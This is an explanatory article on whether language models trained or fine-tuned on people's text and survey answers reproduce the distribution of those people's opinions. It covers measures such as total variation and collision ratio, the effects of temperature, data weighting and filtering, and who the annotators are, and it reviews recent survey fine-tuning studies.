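# Can a fine-tuned language model represent the average of its training population?

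## What does it mean to represent the average of a population?

A large language model is a computer program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. Developers first train it on an enormous amount of writing, mostly from the web, then train it further to follow instructions and give answers that people like. Since most of this material comes from people, many users take a model's answer to a question of opinion as roughly the average view of the people who produced it. Some survey researchers even have models fill in questionnaires in place of human respondents.

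Whether they are right depends on who the people are and what "average" means. A model's training population is the people whose words or answers it learned from, and this population changes from one stage of training to the next. "Average" is harder to define because it has several ordinary meanings, and on a divisive question they refer to very different things.

### From predicted text to survey answers

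Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given the text so far, a model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026), an introduction for researchers, gives the example of a sentence that begins "The study found that". A model might put 8% on "participants", 6% on "women", 5% on "men", 3% on "students" and the rest on thousands of other tokens. In training, the model predicts the next token of a real text, and the developers then adjust its parameters (the numbers inside it, often billions of them) so that it gives the actual token a higher probability. These adjustments are meant to reduce the cross-entropy, which is the average, over all the tokens, of minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual next token.

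This first stage, pretraining, produces a base model, which only continues text. Given an instruction, it may well write more instructions, because a text that starts with one could easily continue with others. Its training population is everyone who wrote the pretraining text.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook by Lambert (2025), uses "post-training" to mean all later training. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Developers collect example requests with good answers and train the model to predict those answers token by token, with the same cross-entropy penalty as before. According to Barolo, InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, was trained on roughly 13,000 examples written by human annotators. Newer systems often use millions of examples, some of them machine-written.

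The same technique works on survey data. Each training example contains a question, the answer a respondent gave, and usually some description of that respondent. Because the people in the training population and their answers are known, this is the cleanest setting for asking whether a model represents its population.

In preference training, raters compare two or more answers to the same request and rank them. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developers train a second network, the reward model, to score answers in a way that predicts these rankings, and then adjust the language model so that high-scoring answers become more probable. Direct preference optimization (DPO) leaves out the reward model and adjusts the language model directly on the comparisons. The population here is the raters, who choose between answers rather than write their own. People can prefer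 an answer that few of them would have given, so even perfect preference training may produce answers unlike what anybody would say.

Researchers commonly get opinions from a finished model with a persona prompt, an instruction to answer as a person with stated traits. A model used this way is called a synthetic respondent. Ziaei (2026), in *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, built personas of about 60 words from the records of the World Values Survey, an international survey of attitudes. One describes a 68-year-old Australian man who is Roman Catholic, traditional, trusting of others and moderately active in his community. The model must then answer with a single number on the question's scale.

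*Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) points out that the practice borrows an assumption from survey research, that an answer is partly a matter of chance. The political scientists Zaller and Feldman proposed in 1992 that people answer a survey question by averaging over whatever considerations come to mind at that moment, so the same person may answer differently next week. Researchers who work with synthetic respondents treat the model as one person drawn from all those who fit the persona, and expect many such draws together to resemble the population.

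### The mean, the mode and the distribution

Suppose 100 people rate a statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and 50 answer 1 and 50 answer 5. The mean answer is 3. A model that always answers 3 matches the mean, but none of the 100 people gave that answer.

The mode, or most common answer, is a different measure. Here 1 and 5 tie for it. If one person switches from 5 to 1, the mode becomes 1, while the mean falls only to 2.96. A model that always answers 1 then gives the most common answer, but its answer differs from those of 49 of the 100 people.

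The response distribution is the share of the population that gives each possible answer, which here is 50% for 1, 0% for 2, 3 and 4, and 50% for 5. A model represents the population in this sense if about half of its answers are 1 and half are 5. Researchers have to sample the model many times to check this, because a single reply can't show a distribution. They can calculate the mean and the mode from the distribution, but not the other way round.

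A real model can closely match a population's average answer without matching the spread of its answers. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), an audit of 31 models as survey respondents, describes a model whose answers to one item averaged 1.99, close to the human average of 2.07. The model answered 2 in 552 of 560 draws, while the 30 humans were spread across four answers: eight chose 1, thirteen chose 2, eight chose 3 and one chose 4.

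A correct mode can also mislead. *Beyond Averages* (Moon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared models with Korean shoppers who had chosen between three brands of instant noodles under twelve different promotions. Its baselines included two very crude predictors built from the shoppers' own data. One predicted only the most popular brand under each promotion, and the other always predicted the overall brand shares. The first was right about the most popular brand every time, but it was further from the shoppers' choices (0.216 against 0.074, where 0 is a perfect match) because it left out everyone who had bought another brand.

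A model can predict individual answers accurately without capturing the population, because accuracy rewards giving the most common answer. Suppose 60% of a group answer yes. A model that always says yes is right 60% of the time, while a model that matches the group by saying yes 60% of the time and no 40% of the time is right only 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of the time. In Ziaei's data, always giving each question's most common answer would score 52.6%, about the same as OpenAI's GPT-4o. Giving the most common answer for each country and question would score 63.2%, despite showing no variation within a country. The best of the sixteen models tested scored 57.9%. The 63.2% is slightly inflated because the most common answers come from the same data used for scoring.

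### Four ways to measure the match

Four measures of how well a model matches a population recur in the literature on synthetic respondents. We can illustrate each with the population split between 1 and 5 and the model that always answers 3.

**Total variation distance** is half the sum of the absolute differences between the model's share and the human share for each answer. In the example, it is ½ × (0.5 + 0 + 1 + 0 + 0.5) = 1. It measures the fraction of the model's answers that would have to change to match the human distribution, from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap).

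**Wasserstein-1 distance.** Total variation ignores how far apart two answers are, so replacing a 5 with a 4 adds as much to it as replacing a 5 with a 1. Wasserstein-1 is the smallest average distance, in steps on the scale, that answers have to move to turn one distribution into the other. Every person in the example is two steps from 3, so the distance is 2. For this reason, *Survey Response Generation* (2025), a comparison of methods for getting survey answers out of models, uses total variation for unordered categories, such as party choice, and Wasserstein-1 for ordered scales.

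The **ratio of standard deviations** is the model's standard deviation divided by the people's. The standard deviation measures how widely answers scatter around their mean. It is 2 for the people and 0 for the model, so the ratio is 0 / 2 = 0. A ratio of 1 means the model's answers have the right amount of spread, and a ratio above 1 means they have too much. At a ratio of 0.5, the model has half the people's standard deviation but only a quarter of their variance, because variance is the square of the standard deviation.

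**Collision ratio.** Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, divide the chance that two independent model answers to the same question agree by the chance that two people's answers agree. Each chance is the sum of the squared shares of the answers. In the example, two people agree with probability 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5 and two model answers always agree, so the ratio is 1 / 0.5 = 2. This means the model offers half as many effective choices as the people do (one instead of two). A ratio above 1 is a sign of mode collapse, where a model gives the same or similar answers more often than the population does. For free text, where two answers hardly ever match word for word, Skobelev and colleagues replace exact agreement with a similarity score between 0 and 1.

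It helps to see how the measures behave on other models that face the same divided population.

| Answers | Mean | Total variation | Wasserstein-1 | Ratio of standard deviations | Collision ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A perfect match: half 1, half 5 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Always 3 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Always 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Half 2, half 4 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Evenly over 1 to 5 | 3 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.71 | 0.4 |

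The model that splits between 2 and 4 has a perfect collision ratio and a perfect mean, but nobody in the population gave either answer. Of the four models that miss, the one that answers at random has the lowest Wasserstein-1 distance, although nobody gave three fifths of its answers. Wasserstein-1 also gives "always 3" and "always 1" the same score, though they are very different mistakes. The collision ratio and the ratio of standard deviations measure only variety, so they need to be used with a distance measure.

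### What temperature does to a split

Changing the temperature, T, changes a model's response distribution without any further training. Temperature controls how strongly the model favours the most likely candidates when it picks its next token. *Improving Diversity in Language Models* (2025) describes this as raising every candidate's probability to the power 1/T, then dividing by the total so that the probabilities add up to 1. At T = 1, the probabilities stay the same.

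Suppose a model puts 60% on yes and 40% on no, matching its population. Sampling at T = 0.5 squares these probabilities to 0.36 and 0.16, and dividing by their sum gives 69% and 31%. At T = 0.25 they are raised to the fourth power, and the split is 84% to 16%. In the limit, at T = 0, the model always says yes. The population then looks unanimous even though two in five people would say no, and what the model learned has not changed. Temperatures above 1 move the split closer to even, so T = 2 gives 55% to 45%.

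Barolo warns of a bias towards "average" outputs in text generation, with rare views underrepresented. "Average" here means the typical answer. But sampling at T = 1 does not favour the typical answer beyond its share, since a view with a probability of 40% appears in 40% of draws. The bias comes from sampling at a lower temperature or from the model's probabilities themselves.

Changing the temperature is a poor way to correct a model whose probabilities already differ from the population's. Mattei and Loureiro (2026) stress in *The Well-Tempered Classifier* that temperature never changes the order of the options, so a model that puts 60% on yes where the population puts 40% will favour yes at every temperature. High temperatures also make many outputs invalid. *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026) tested a set of models at temperatures from 0.5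 to 5 on prompts that called for answers with a particular distribution. At T = 3, no model produced more than 30% valid outputs, and at T = 5 almost no outputs were valid.

When an answer is longer than one token, even a temperature of 0 does not guarantee the mode, because models apply temperature to each token separately and not to the answer as a whole. If 40% of a model's answers are "No", 33% are "Yes, always" and 27% are "Yes, sometimes", the most common answer is "No". But at T = 0 the model first picks "Yes" (60% in total) over "No" (40%), then "always" over "sometimes", and so answers "Yes, always". Mattei and Loureiro construct a two-token model in which raising the temperature makes the answers less varied over part of the range. They leave open how much this matters in real systems, but it should not matter for a survey question with a one-digit answer.

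Outside researchers cannot change the temperature of many commercial models. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* record that Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 return an error for any temperature other than the default, and that the company dropped the parameter from its Python library in August 2026. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.4*, that model accepts a temperature and returns token probabilities only with its reasoning effort set to "none", and the original GPT-5 does neither. Researchers must therefore either ask the same question many times at the default setting and count the answers, or ask the model for the percentages. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) tests both kinds of prompt, and *Emulate or Estimate?* (2026) uses the word "emulation" only for adding up individual simulated replies. The two methods can produce different distributions from the same model.

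### Which average suits which use

A pollster who wants a rough forecast needs the share of people who give each answer, or sometimes only the mean, so it matters little whether any single synthetic respondent is believable. For this purpose, *Probable but Not Valid* (2026) accepts model answers, averaged over real profiles from the target population, as a cheap first estimate, although they did worse than the answer frequencies of other respondents. It also warns that a model's error is a bias, which does not shrink as respondents are added, unlike the random error in an ordinary poll. Ten thousand synthetic respondents will therefore be as wrong as one thousand, but with a misleadingly narrow margin of error.

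The same audit advises against using synthetic answers to decide how many people a real survey should recruit. The spread of the answers matters here even if their mean is perfect. In one class of models the audit tested, the standard deviation on a typical question was between 0.24 and 0.59 times the human value. The number of respondents needed for a given precision is proportional to the square of the standard deviation, so a planner who trusted these models would recruit between 6% and 35% of the people required.

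A simulated crowd, such as a stand-in electorate for testing a policy, has stricter requirements. It must reproduce the whole distribution of answers, including those of minorities, and each simulated person must combine answers in ways that real people do. Suppose that people split evenly between 1 and 5 on two questions, and that everyone gives the same answer to both. A model that draws each answer independently matches both distributions exactly, but half of its respondents combine a 1 with a 5, which no real person does. *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* (2026) proposes a measure of this problem, the respondent coverage gap, which compares the synthetic respondents with the human ones. The standard is how close a second sample of humans would come, since the aim is to resemble a population, not to copy its members. By that standard, none of the synthetic populations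 in the study was yet an adequate substitute for a human one.

Someone who asks a chat assistant how people usually sign off a business email wants the mode, or most common answer. Variety would be unhelpful, so a low temperature does no harm. Giving only the most common answer becomes a problem when people differ on the question. If 51 people hold one view and 49 hold another, the most common answer represents barely half of them. If they are split evenly, there is no most common answer, and a single answer can be accurate only if it describes the split.

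## Why would training make a model match a population, and which population?

Pretraining and supervised fine-tuning both aim to reduce cross-entropy, which is lowest when the model gives each answer a probability equal to its share of the training data. This follows from the mathematics of the loss and holds for any kind of model, but it doesn't determine how close real training comes to the minimum or whose answers the data contain.

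### The lowest possible loss

Suppose that 60 of 100 people answer yes to a question and 40 answer no, and that a model gives yes the probability q. Each yes in the data adds −ln q to the loss and each no adds −ln(1 − q), so the average loss per answer is:

L(q) = −0.6 ln q − 0.4 ln(1 − q)

The loss is 0.673 at q = 0.6, 0.693 at q = 0.5 and 0.984 at q = 0.9. The slope, −0.6/q + 0.4/(1 − q), is zero only at q = 0.6, so any other probability gives a higher loss. With more than two answers, the loss is also lowest when the model's probabilities match the share of people who gave each answer. Giving yes a probability of 1 would maximise accuracy, but the loss would be infinite because 40 people answered no.

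Even the best model has a loss of 0.673, since people disagree and no model can predict which of them will say no. The excess over this minimum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the population p to the model q:

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(a) ln [p(a) / q(a)], summed over the answers a

The divergence is 0.984 − 0.673 = 0.311 for the model at 0.9 and 0.020 for the model at 0.5. It is zero only when the model matches the population exactly. It is larger when a model is overconfident about a divided population than when it is underconfident about a united one. A model that puts 90% on yes when 60% of people say yes has a divergence of 0.311, but the divergence is only 0.226 if those two percentages are swapped.

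### From the loss to the variety of answers

Skobelev and colleagues use the KL divergence to limit how far a model's variety can stray from the population's. They measure variety by the collision probability C, the chance that two independent answers agree, and prove that:

|C(p) − C(q)| ≤ √KL(p‖q)

In the example, two people agree with probability 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52, and two answers from the model at 0.9 agree with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. The gap is 0.30, below the bound of √0.311 = 0.56.

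The proof uses pairs of answers. The gap is at most the total variation distance between the population's pairs and the model's pairs, which is 0.45 here. Pinsker's inequality limits that distance to the square root of half the KL divergence between the pairs. The divergence for a pair of independent answers is twice that for a single answer, so the distance is at most the square root of the single-answer divergence.

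The bound holds in only one direction. If 60% of the population says yes, a model that puts 40% on yes has the same collision probability as the population, 0.52, but favors no, the minority answer.

The bound also weakens as answers get longer, because the divergences of the individual tokens add up. If the average divergence is 0.01 per token, the bound is 0.1 for a one-token answer and 0.5 for 25 tokens. At 100 tokens it reaches 1, which is uninformative because two probabilities can never differ by more than 1. The theorem is therefore most useful for short answers, such as survey responses, and of little use for essays.

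It also leaves open whether a model will be too repetitive or too varied. For this, Skobelev and colleagues imagine training the same model many times, each time on a fresh sample from the population. They split the average collision gap into three parts:

average gap = variance + squared bias + 2 Σ p(a) b(a)

The variance measures how much the trained models differ from one another. The bias b(a) is the average model's probability for answer a minus the population's share. The last part, called alignment, is positive when the bias favours common answers and negative when it favours rare ones. Variance and squared bias can only make the models more repetitive, so any excess variety must come from negative alignment.

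For the population that splits 60 to 40, the parts work out as follows.

| Probability of yes in the trained models | Variance | Squared bias | Alignment | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 in half of them, 0.4 in the rest | 0.08 | 0 | 0 | +0.08 |
| 0.5 in all of them | 0 | 0.02 | −0.04 | −0.02 |
| 0.9 in all of them | 0 | 0.18 | 0.12 | +0.30 |

The models in the top row are right on average, but a typical one is more repetitive than the population, because nothing at 0.4 offsets the extra agreement at 0.8.

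To measure the parts separately, Skobelev and colleagues needed a population whose true probabilities they knew, so they invented two languages. For each language, they trained 100 small models at each of 100 sample sizes. In one language, the models started from random settings, and their output was too varied at the smallest sample sizes and too repetitive at most of the larger ones. In the other, the researchers first trained the models to favour a few common tokens. After 500 training sequences, these models repeated themselves about 4.5 times as often as the language did, and the variance between runs was more than enough to account for the excess repetition. More data brought the models closer to the target in both languages, as it did when the researchers fine-tuned larger models on survey answers.

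Some of the sameness of fine-tuned models is therefore ordinary sampling error, which more data can cure.

### What the argument assumes

The argument holds only with enough data. Ten people drawn from the population above will split exactly six to four only about a quarter of the time, so a model that fits such a sample perfectly will usually have the wrong split.

It also needs a good fit, which is harder to guarantee in pretraining because the same question rarely appears twice in the same words, so a model has to carry over what it learned from similar passages. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) explain why a model may still achieve a weaker property, calibration. A calibrated model that puts 70% on its top answer is right about 70% of the time. If it were right only 60% of the time, it could lower its loss by moving some probability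 to other answers whenever the top answer has 70%. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is calibrated exactly when no simple correction of this type would lower the loss. They then assume, with partial proofs, that pretraining produces models that meet this condition.

Their experiments support this. They tested models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters on four sets of questions with known answers. Base models that replied in a word or a sentence were reliably well calibrated at temperature 1. Instruction-tuned models were not, and neither were base models that reasoned step by step before answering.

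A model can be calibrated, though, without matching the population on any question, because calibration is averaged over many questions. Suppose 90% of people say yes to half of the questions and 30% say yes to the other half. A model that always puts 60% on yes is perfectly calibrated, since 60% of all the answers are yes, but it is off by 30 percentage points on every question.

There is more reason to doubt that a model matches its population when the texts are longer. The unpredictability of a perfect model's own writing would equal the model's loss on human writing. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) reports a gap between the two in base models at temperature 1. Instruction tuning reduced the gap in most of the model families tested but increased it in Llama 3, where the researchers suspected a fault in their set-up.

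Finally, the argument applies only to models trained to predict people's words and sampled at temperature 1. Any other temperature changes the split that the model learned. Preference training has a different optimum, and Skobelev and colleagues note that this optimum can differ from the human distribution no matter how much data there is.

### Texts and people

Even a model that matches its data exactly will give more weight to people who write more, because the data are texts. Suppose 90 people write one post each and 10 people write 90 posts each. The 90 people then supply 90 of the 990 posts, or 9%. If they all favour a policy and the other 10 all oppose it, support is 90% among the people but 9% among the posts, and a perfectly trained model will assign support a probability of 9%.

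If person i writes nᵢ texts and gives answer a with probability pᵢ(a), the model's target is Σ nᵢ pᵢ(a) / Σ nᵢ, so people who write nothing have no weight. An opinion poll estimates the plain average of pᵢ(a) over everyone. The two agree when everyone writes the same amount, or when the amount people write is unrelated to what they think. Length also matters, because training averages over tokens. If the 10 prolific writers also write posts twice as long, the share of the other 90 falls to 5%. Copies of a text add to its weight too, unless developers remove them.

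Survey fine-tuning largely avoids this problem, since each respondent normally answers a question once.

Which population the model matches may also depend on the prompt. A model learns what tends to follow a particular piece of text, so a question worded like a post on a parenting forum should draw the kind of answer that people give on parenting forums. The model may therefore have no single average, because each way of asking may draw on a different mix of writers.

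For *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) studied who makes English web pages by searching Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers use for pretraining. They found 10.3 million websites with a page about their creator. Three quarters of the sites belonged to organisations, whose pages may not express any one person's opinion. Where the researchers could identify a country, it was most often the United States or the United Kingdom. Among individuals, the largest occupational group was arts, design, entertainment, sports and media, with 1.1 million sites, compared with 308,000 for teaching and library work. The survey leaves out sites without a page about their creator, and it counts websites rather than the amount of text on them.

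Writers also choose what to publish. A diner who had an unremarkable meal has little reason to review it, so a model could match a restaurant's reviews perfectly and still misrepresent its customers' opinions.

The text also reveals little about the writer. *Improving Romanian LLM Pretraining Data using Diversity and Quality Filtering* (2025) used a classifier to grade Romanian web text by educational level, and put more than 80% of it at primary or middle school level and only about 1% beyond high school. These figures don't measure the writers' own schooling, because highly educated people can also write simple text.

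### What filters remove

Developers rarely train on the whole archive because much of it is boilerplate, code or pornography. They use automatic filters to find the better text. A common filter is a classifier trained to distinguish a reference collection, such as Wikipedia, from ordinary web pages. It gives high scores to pages that resemble the reference collection.

Lucy and colleagues ran ten quality and language filters on their websites, including a quality filter that used pages linked from Reddit as its reference. When they kept only the top-scoring tenth of all pages, they kept 43% of game developers' pages. When they removed only the lowest-scoring tenth, they removed 31% of home inspectors' pages. With a filter that ignored occupation, both figures would have been about 10%. Across the quality classifiers, pages by people in less prestigious occupations scored slightly lower.

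The language filters were meant to keep English text, and the researchers had already limited their collection to pages that were probably in English. Even so, one filter was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page from Eastern Asia as one from Northern Europe. Some of the pages were bilingual, and the filters also misclassified the names of products, people and places as foreign text.

The researchers had predicted that filters would favour the polished pages of organisations, but individuals' pages did better. One set of rules, for example, removed 25.9% of individuals' pages and 28.3% of organisations' pages. Unexpectedly, a country's wealth had no significant relationship with its scores. Within the United States, however, *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (Gururangan et al., 2022) found that the quality filter for OpenAI's GPT-3 gave higher scores to high school newspapers from wealthier,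 more educated and urban areas.

*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) compared four filters for offensive content on sentences from Common Crawl. One filter, a list of sexual words, flagged 77% of the sentences that mentioned transgender people and 49% of those that mentioned cisgender people. Another, a list of slurs, flagged a slightly larger share of the sentences that mentioned cisgender people. All of these sentences had already triggered at least one of the four filters, so the percentages do not measure how much of all writing about each group is lost. Two linguistics students who reviewed a sample of 500 sentences would have kept 88.5% of what the filters flagged.

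Filtering is still normal practice. The developers of *Apertus* (2025), an open model, used English web collections that classifiers had selected for educational or knowledge-rich content. According to *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), some developers now use an existing language model to judge text quality, so its output helps determine the next model's training population. It is less clear how much filtering changes a model's opinions. Lucy and colleagues measured which pages the filters removed, but did not train models to measure the effect.

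### Who writes and rates the example answers

Post-training can involve a much smaller group of people. To train InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors to write example answers and rank the model's outputs (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022). According to *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025), a survey of developers' public documents, 53% of the contractors were from South-East Asia and 17% from the United States, 75% were under 35, and 90% had an undergraduate or master's degree. These figures are unreliable because they come from a voluntary questionnaire that only 19 contractors answered.

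OpenAI screened the contractors by testing how often they agreed with its researchers about which texts were sensitive and which answers were better, with a rough cutoff of 75%. The company wanted consistent work rather than a sample that represented any population. Its researchers wrote that "we are aligning to our preferences, as the researchers designing this study". *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) accordingly treats the contractors as extensions of the designers, not as independent evidence about what the public wants.

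The contractors still disagreed on many examples; they agreed about 73% of the time. For most comparisons, only one contractor gave a ranking, which makes it hard to see where the group was divided.

The cross-entropy argument also applies to the example answers. With enough of them, a model approaches the distribution of what these contractors would write under these instructions, which can be very different from what they believe. A contractor with strong views on immigration, asked for a helpful and harmless reply, may well write a balanced summary, and the model learns to write that summary.

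Anthropic recruited raters differently for its early models. According to Chalkidis, they all lived in the United States, 68% were White and more than 70% had a degree. Anthropic selected its most prolific workers and did not screen them for agreement. Chalkidis found little or no information about the raters for either company's later models. He also notes that developers increasingly replace human ratings with feedback from other models.

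The workforce has since grown and become more specialised. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) describes platforms such as Mercor that find doctors, lawyers and engineers to teach and grade models. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026) reports Mercor's figure of about 30,000 professionals working on its platform each week. On one project, several hundred people wrote sample questions, ideal answers and detailed grading criteria. bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) adds that many of these workers are laid-off professionals, underemployed writers and recent graduates with advanced degrees. This group is far larger than OpenAI's 40 contractors, but it is no more typical of the public because employers pick its members for their expertise.

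### A chess model that beat its training population

A model can also imitate a population and end up better than anyone in it. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained small models to predict the next move in human games from Lichess, a free chess site. One model was trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300, and a third up to 1500. The models learned from the moves and results, without being given the rules or the board position. The researchers then rated each model over 300 games against Stockfish, a chess program.

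At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached ratings of around 1500. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass those players.

The low temperature is essential. At temperature 1, a perfectly trained model plays each move as often as its players do on average. Its expected result in any position is then the average of theirs, which cannot be higher than the best player's. (The proof assumes that every player is equally likely to have supplied any given move.)

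Lowering the temperature shifts the model from this average toward the players' most common choice. Suppose that in a certain position each player finds the best move 40% of the time and makes each of six mistakes 10% of the time. A model that learns these probabilities and samples at temperature 1 makes a mistake 60% of the time, just as the players do. At temperature 0.5 it finds the best move 73% of the time, and near zero it almost always does, because no single mistake is as common as the best move.

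The measurements fit this explanation. For the model trained on players rated up to 1000, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the share of moves that matched Stockfish's first choice from 22.6% to 29.6%. Stockfish's estimate of the model's average chance of winning rose only from 37.8% to 40.0%. Most of the improvement came from a small number of positions.

A vote can only remove mistakes that players do not share. If most of them make the same mistake in some position, a model at a low temperature will make it every time. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this kind of limit held back the model trained on players rated up to 1500. In common positions, the moves in its training games were less varied than those in the other two datasets, so there were fewer unshared mistakes to remove. This explanation is plausible, but it rests on three datasets and was not tested directly. A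 follow-up paper, *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), calls the voting effect "skill denoising" and describes two other ways a model can outperform its sources, skill selection and skill generalization.

Voting works in chess because some moves are better than others. But on a question of opinion, people in the minority haven't made a mistake, so a vote only removes their view.

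## How well do models fine-tuned on people's answers match those people?

Two papers from September 2026 reached nearly opposite conclusions about how well models fine-tuned on survey answers match the respondents. Skobelev and colleagues found that with enough data, supervised fine-tuning makes a model's answers about as varied as the respondents' own. Ziaei found that fine-tuning made models better at predicting individuals but left their answers far too uniform, most of all in Nigeria, Ethiopia and Kenya.

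### A close match on familiar questions

Skobelev and colleagues fine-tuned four small chat models on answers from the World Values Survey and two American surveys, the General Social Survey (GSS) and the American National Election Studies. Two of the models came from Google's Gemma family and two from Alibaba's Qwen family, and each had at most 4 billion parameters. They fine-tuned the models with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes a model's own parameters and trains a small set of added ones, here less than 1% of the total. Each prompt described a demographic group by traits such as age, sex, region and education, then gave a question with lettered options. The researchers compared the model's probability for each letter with the answers of everyone in the group, whenever at least 60 people had answered.

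Before training, three of the models had median collision ratios between 1.61 and 2.92, where 1 is the human level. The fourth, Qwen3.5-2B, started close to that level, with ratios from 0.99 to 1.10. A little training made it worse, and its ratio on the GSS rose to 2.22 before falling. Beyond about 3,000 training examples, all twelve combinations of model and survey had a median within 10% of 1.

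The answers themselves improved, as did their variety. With all the training data (4.7 million answers for the GSS), the median total variation distance (the share of answers that would have to change to match people's) fell from 0.32–0.76 to 0.06–0.11.

These comparisons include the people whose answers the models trained on. Among respondents whose answers were not used to train the models or monitor training, the median collision ratios were still between 1.03 and 1.08. The distances were much larger, from 0.19 to 0.28, but many of these groups were tiny, some with only five people. If a group splits 60 to 40, even a perfect model of the group will be 0.17 away, on average, from the answers of five of its members. Much of the distance is probably sampling noise.

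The GSS part of the study used 376 questions, so 3,000 examples amount to about eight answers per question, spread over many demographic groups. That is too few for a model to learn how each group's answers to a question are distributed. The early improvement probably comes from learning how much people generally disagree on survey questions, and the closer fit to particular questions comes later, with more data.

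Skobelev and colleagues found much the same with computer programs. They trained the four models on Python solutions that people had submitted to programming contests, and measured how similar in structure two solutions to the same problem were. A ratio below 1 means that a model's solutions varied more than people's. Training moved the two Qwen models from 0.74 and 0.84 to 0.92 and 1.00, and the more repetitive of the Gemma models from 1.64 to 0.97. These figures cover only programs with valid syntax, which one of the Qwen models produced just 13.5% of the time before training.

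### More accuracy and less disagreement

Ziaei trained models on 15 questions from the World Values Survey and tested them on six others, using respondents from 12 countries. At a temperature of 0, each model gave its single most likely answer for each respondent's persona.

The study compared several training methods. The first was supervised fine-tuning on respondents' answers. The second was DPO, in which each training pair contained a respondent's own answer, marked as better, and a different answer someone else gave to the same question, marked as worse. The third was group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning in which the model answers the same prompt several times (eight in this study), a formula scores the answers, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely.

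The larger model was Tulu 3 70B, an open chat model built on Meta's Llama 3.1. Its developers had already put it through preference training.

| Model | Accuracy | Ratio of standard deviations | Wasserstein-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 70B, no survey training | 49.7% | 0.64 | 0.69 |
| Tulu 3 70B, DPO | 57.9% | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B, no survey training | 38.4% | 0.73 | 1.01 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B, SFT | 52.9% | 0.68 | 0.89 |
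| Qwen 3.5 9B, DPO | 53.0% | 0.62 | 0.73 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B, GRPO with a reward for matching the respondent | 38.6% | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B, GRPO with a reward for common answers | 47.5% | 0.21 | 0.84 |

The most accurate model kept half of the human spread. Its accuracy lies between those of two baselines that always give the most common answer (52.6% by question, 63.2% by country and question). Those baselines have no spread within a country, so a model that moves towards them gains accuracy and loses spread. The Wasserstein-1 distances still fell, because the fine-tuned models' answers shifted along the scale towards people's answers. However, the Llama base model that Tulu was built on, which had no survey training, had a slightly lower distance (0.52) than any of the fine-tuned models.

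The two GRPO runs failed in different ways. The first gave full marks for matching the respondent's answer exactly and fewer the further away the model's answer was. It changed almost nothing. Ziaei attributes this to people with the same persona answering differently, which makes the rewards inconsistent, but SFT and DPO learned from equally noisy answers. The second run rewarded each answer by how common it was in the respondent's country, relative to the most common one. This favors always giving the most common answer over matching the distribution. If 60% of people say yes and 40% say no, a yes earns 1 and a no earns 0.67, so a model that matches the population earns 0.87 on average, while one that always says yes earns 1.

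The fine-tuned Tulu model could be accurate for a country and still lose most of the spread in its people's answers. It was right for 60.9% of Nigerian answers, better than its overall score, but kept only 11% of their spread. In Ethiopia it was right 66.5% of the time and kept 16%. In the United Kingdom it was right only 53.5% of the time but kept 87%.

A model that gives one answer per persona unavoidably loses some of the spread in human answers. Ziaei estimates that a predictor giving the exact mean answer for each persona would keep about 31% of that spread, because it would show the differences between personas but not those among people who share a persona. The Tulu model kept more than such a predictor would in nine countries. It kept less in Nigeria, Ethiopia and Kenya, so its answers there missed differences that the personas do predict.

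The most extreme case is a question about whether a man can be justified in beating his wife, on a scale from 1 (never) to 10 (always). The fine-tuned Tulu model answered 1 for all 1,544 respondents. The average answer in Kenya was 3.44, with a standard deviation of 2.95. Ziaei blames DPO for reinforcing the socially desirable answer, but I doubt the survey training is at fault.

Tulu answered 1 every time on this question, which may well come from its earlier training rather than from DPO on the survey answers. The DPO pairs favoured whatever respondents had said, and the Qwen model kept about the right spread on the same question after the same kind of DPO (a ratio of 1.02). GPT-4o, which had no survey training, also answered 1 every time.

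### Attempts to restore the spread

A temperature of 0 hides any disagreement a model has learned, so Ziaei retested the two DPO models at 0.5, 0.7 and 1. The higher temperatures made very little difference. At temperature 1, only 3.7% of the Tulu model's answers changed, and its ratio of standard deviations rose from 0.50 to 0.51. For the Qwen model, 7.1% of answers changed and the ratio rose from 0.62 to 0.65, but its answers got no closer to the human ones.

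If only 3.7% of the Tulu model's answers change at temperature 1, the model must give its top answer a probability of about 96% on average. But that answer matches the respondent's only 58% of the time. Ziaei did not measure these probabilities directly or try temperatures above 1.

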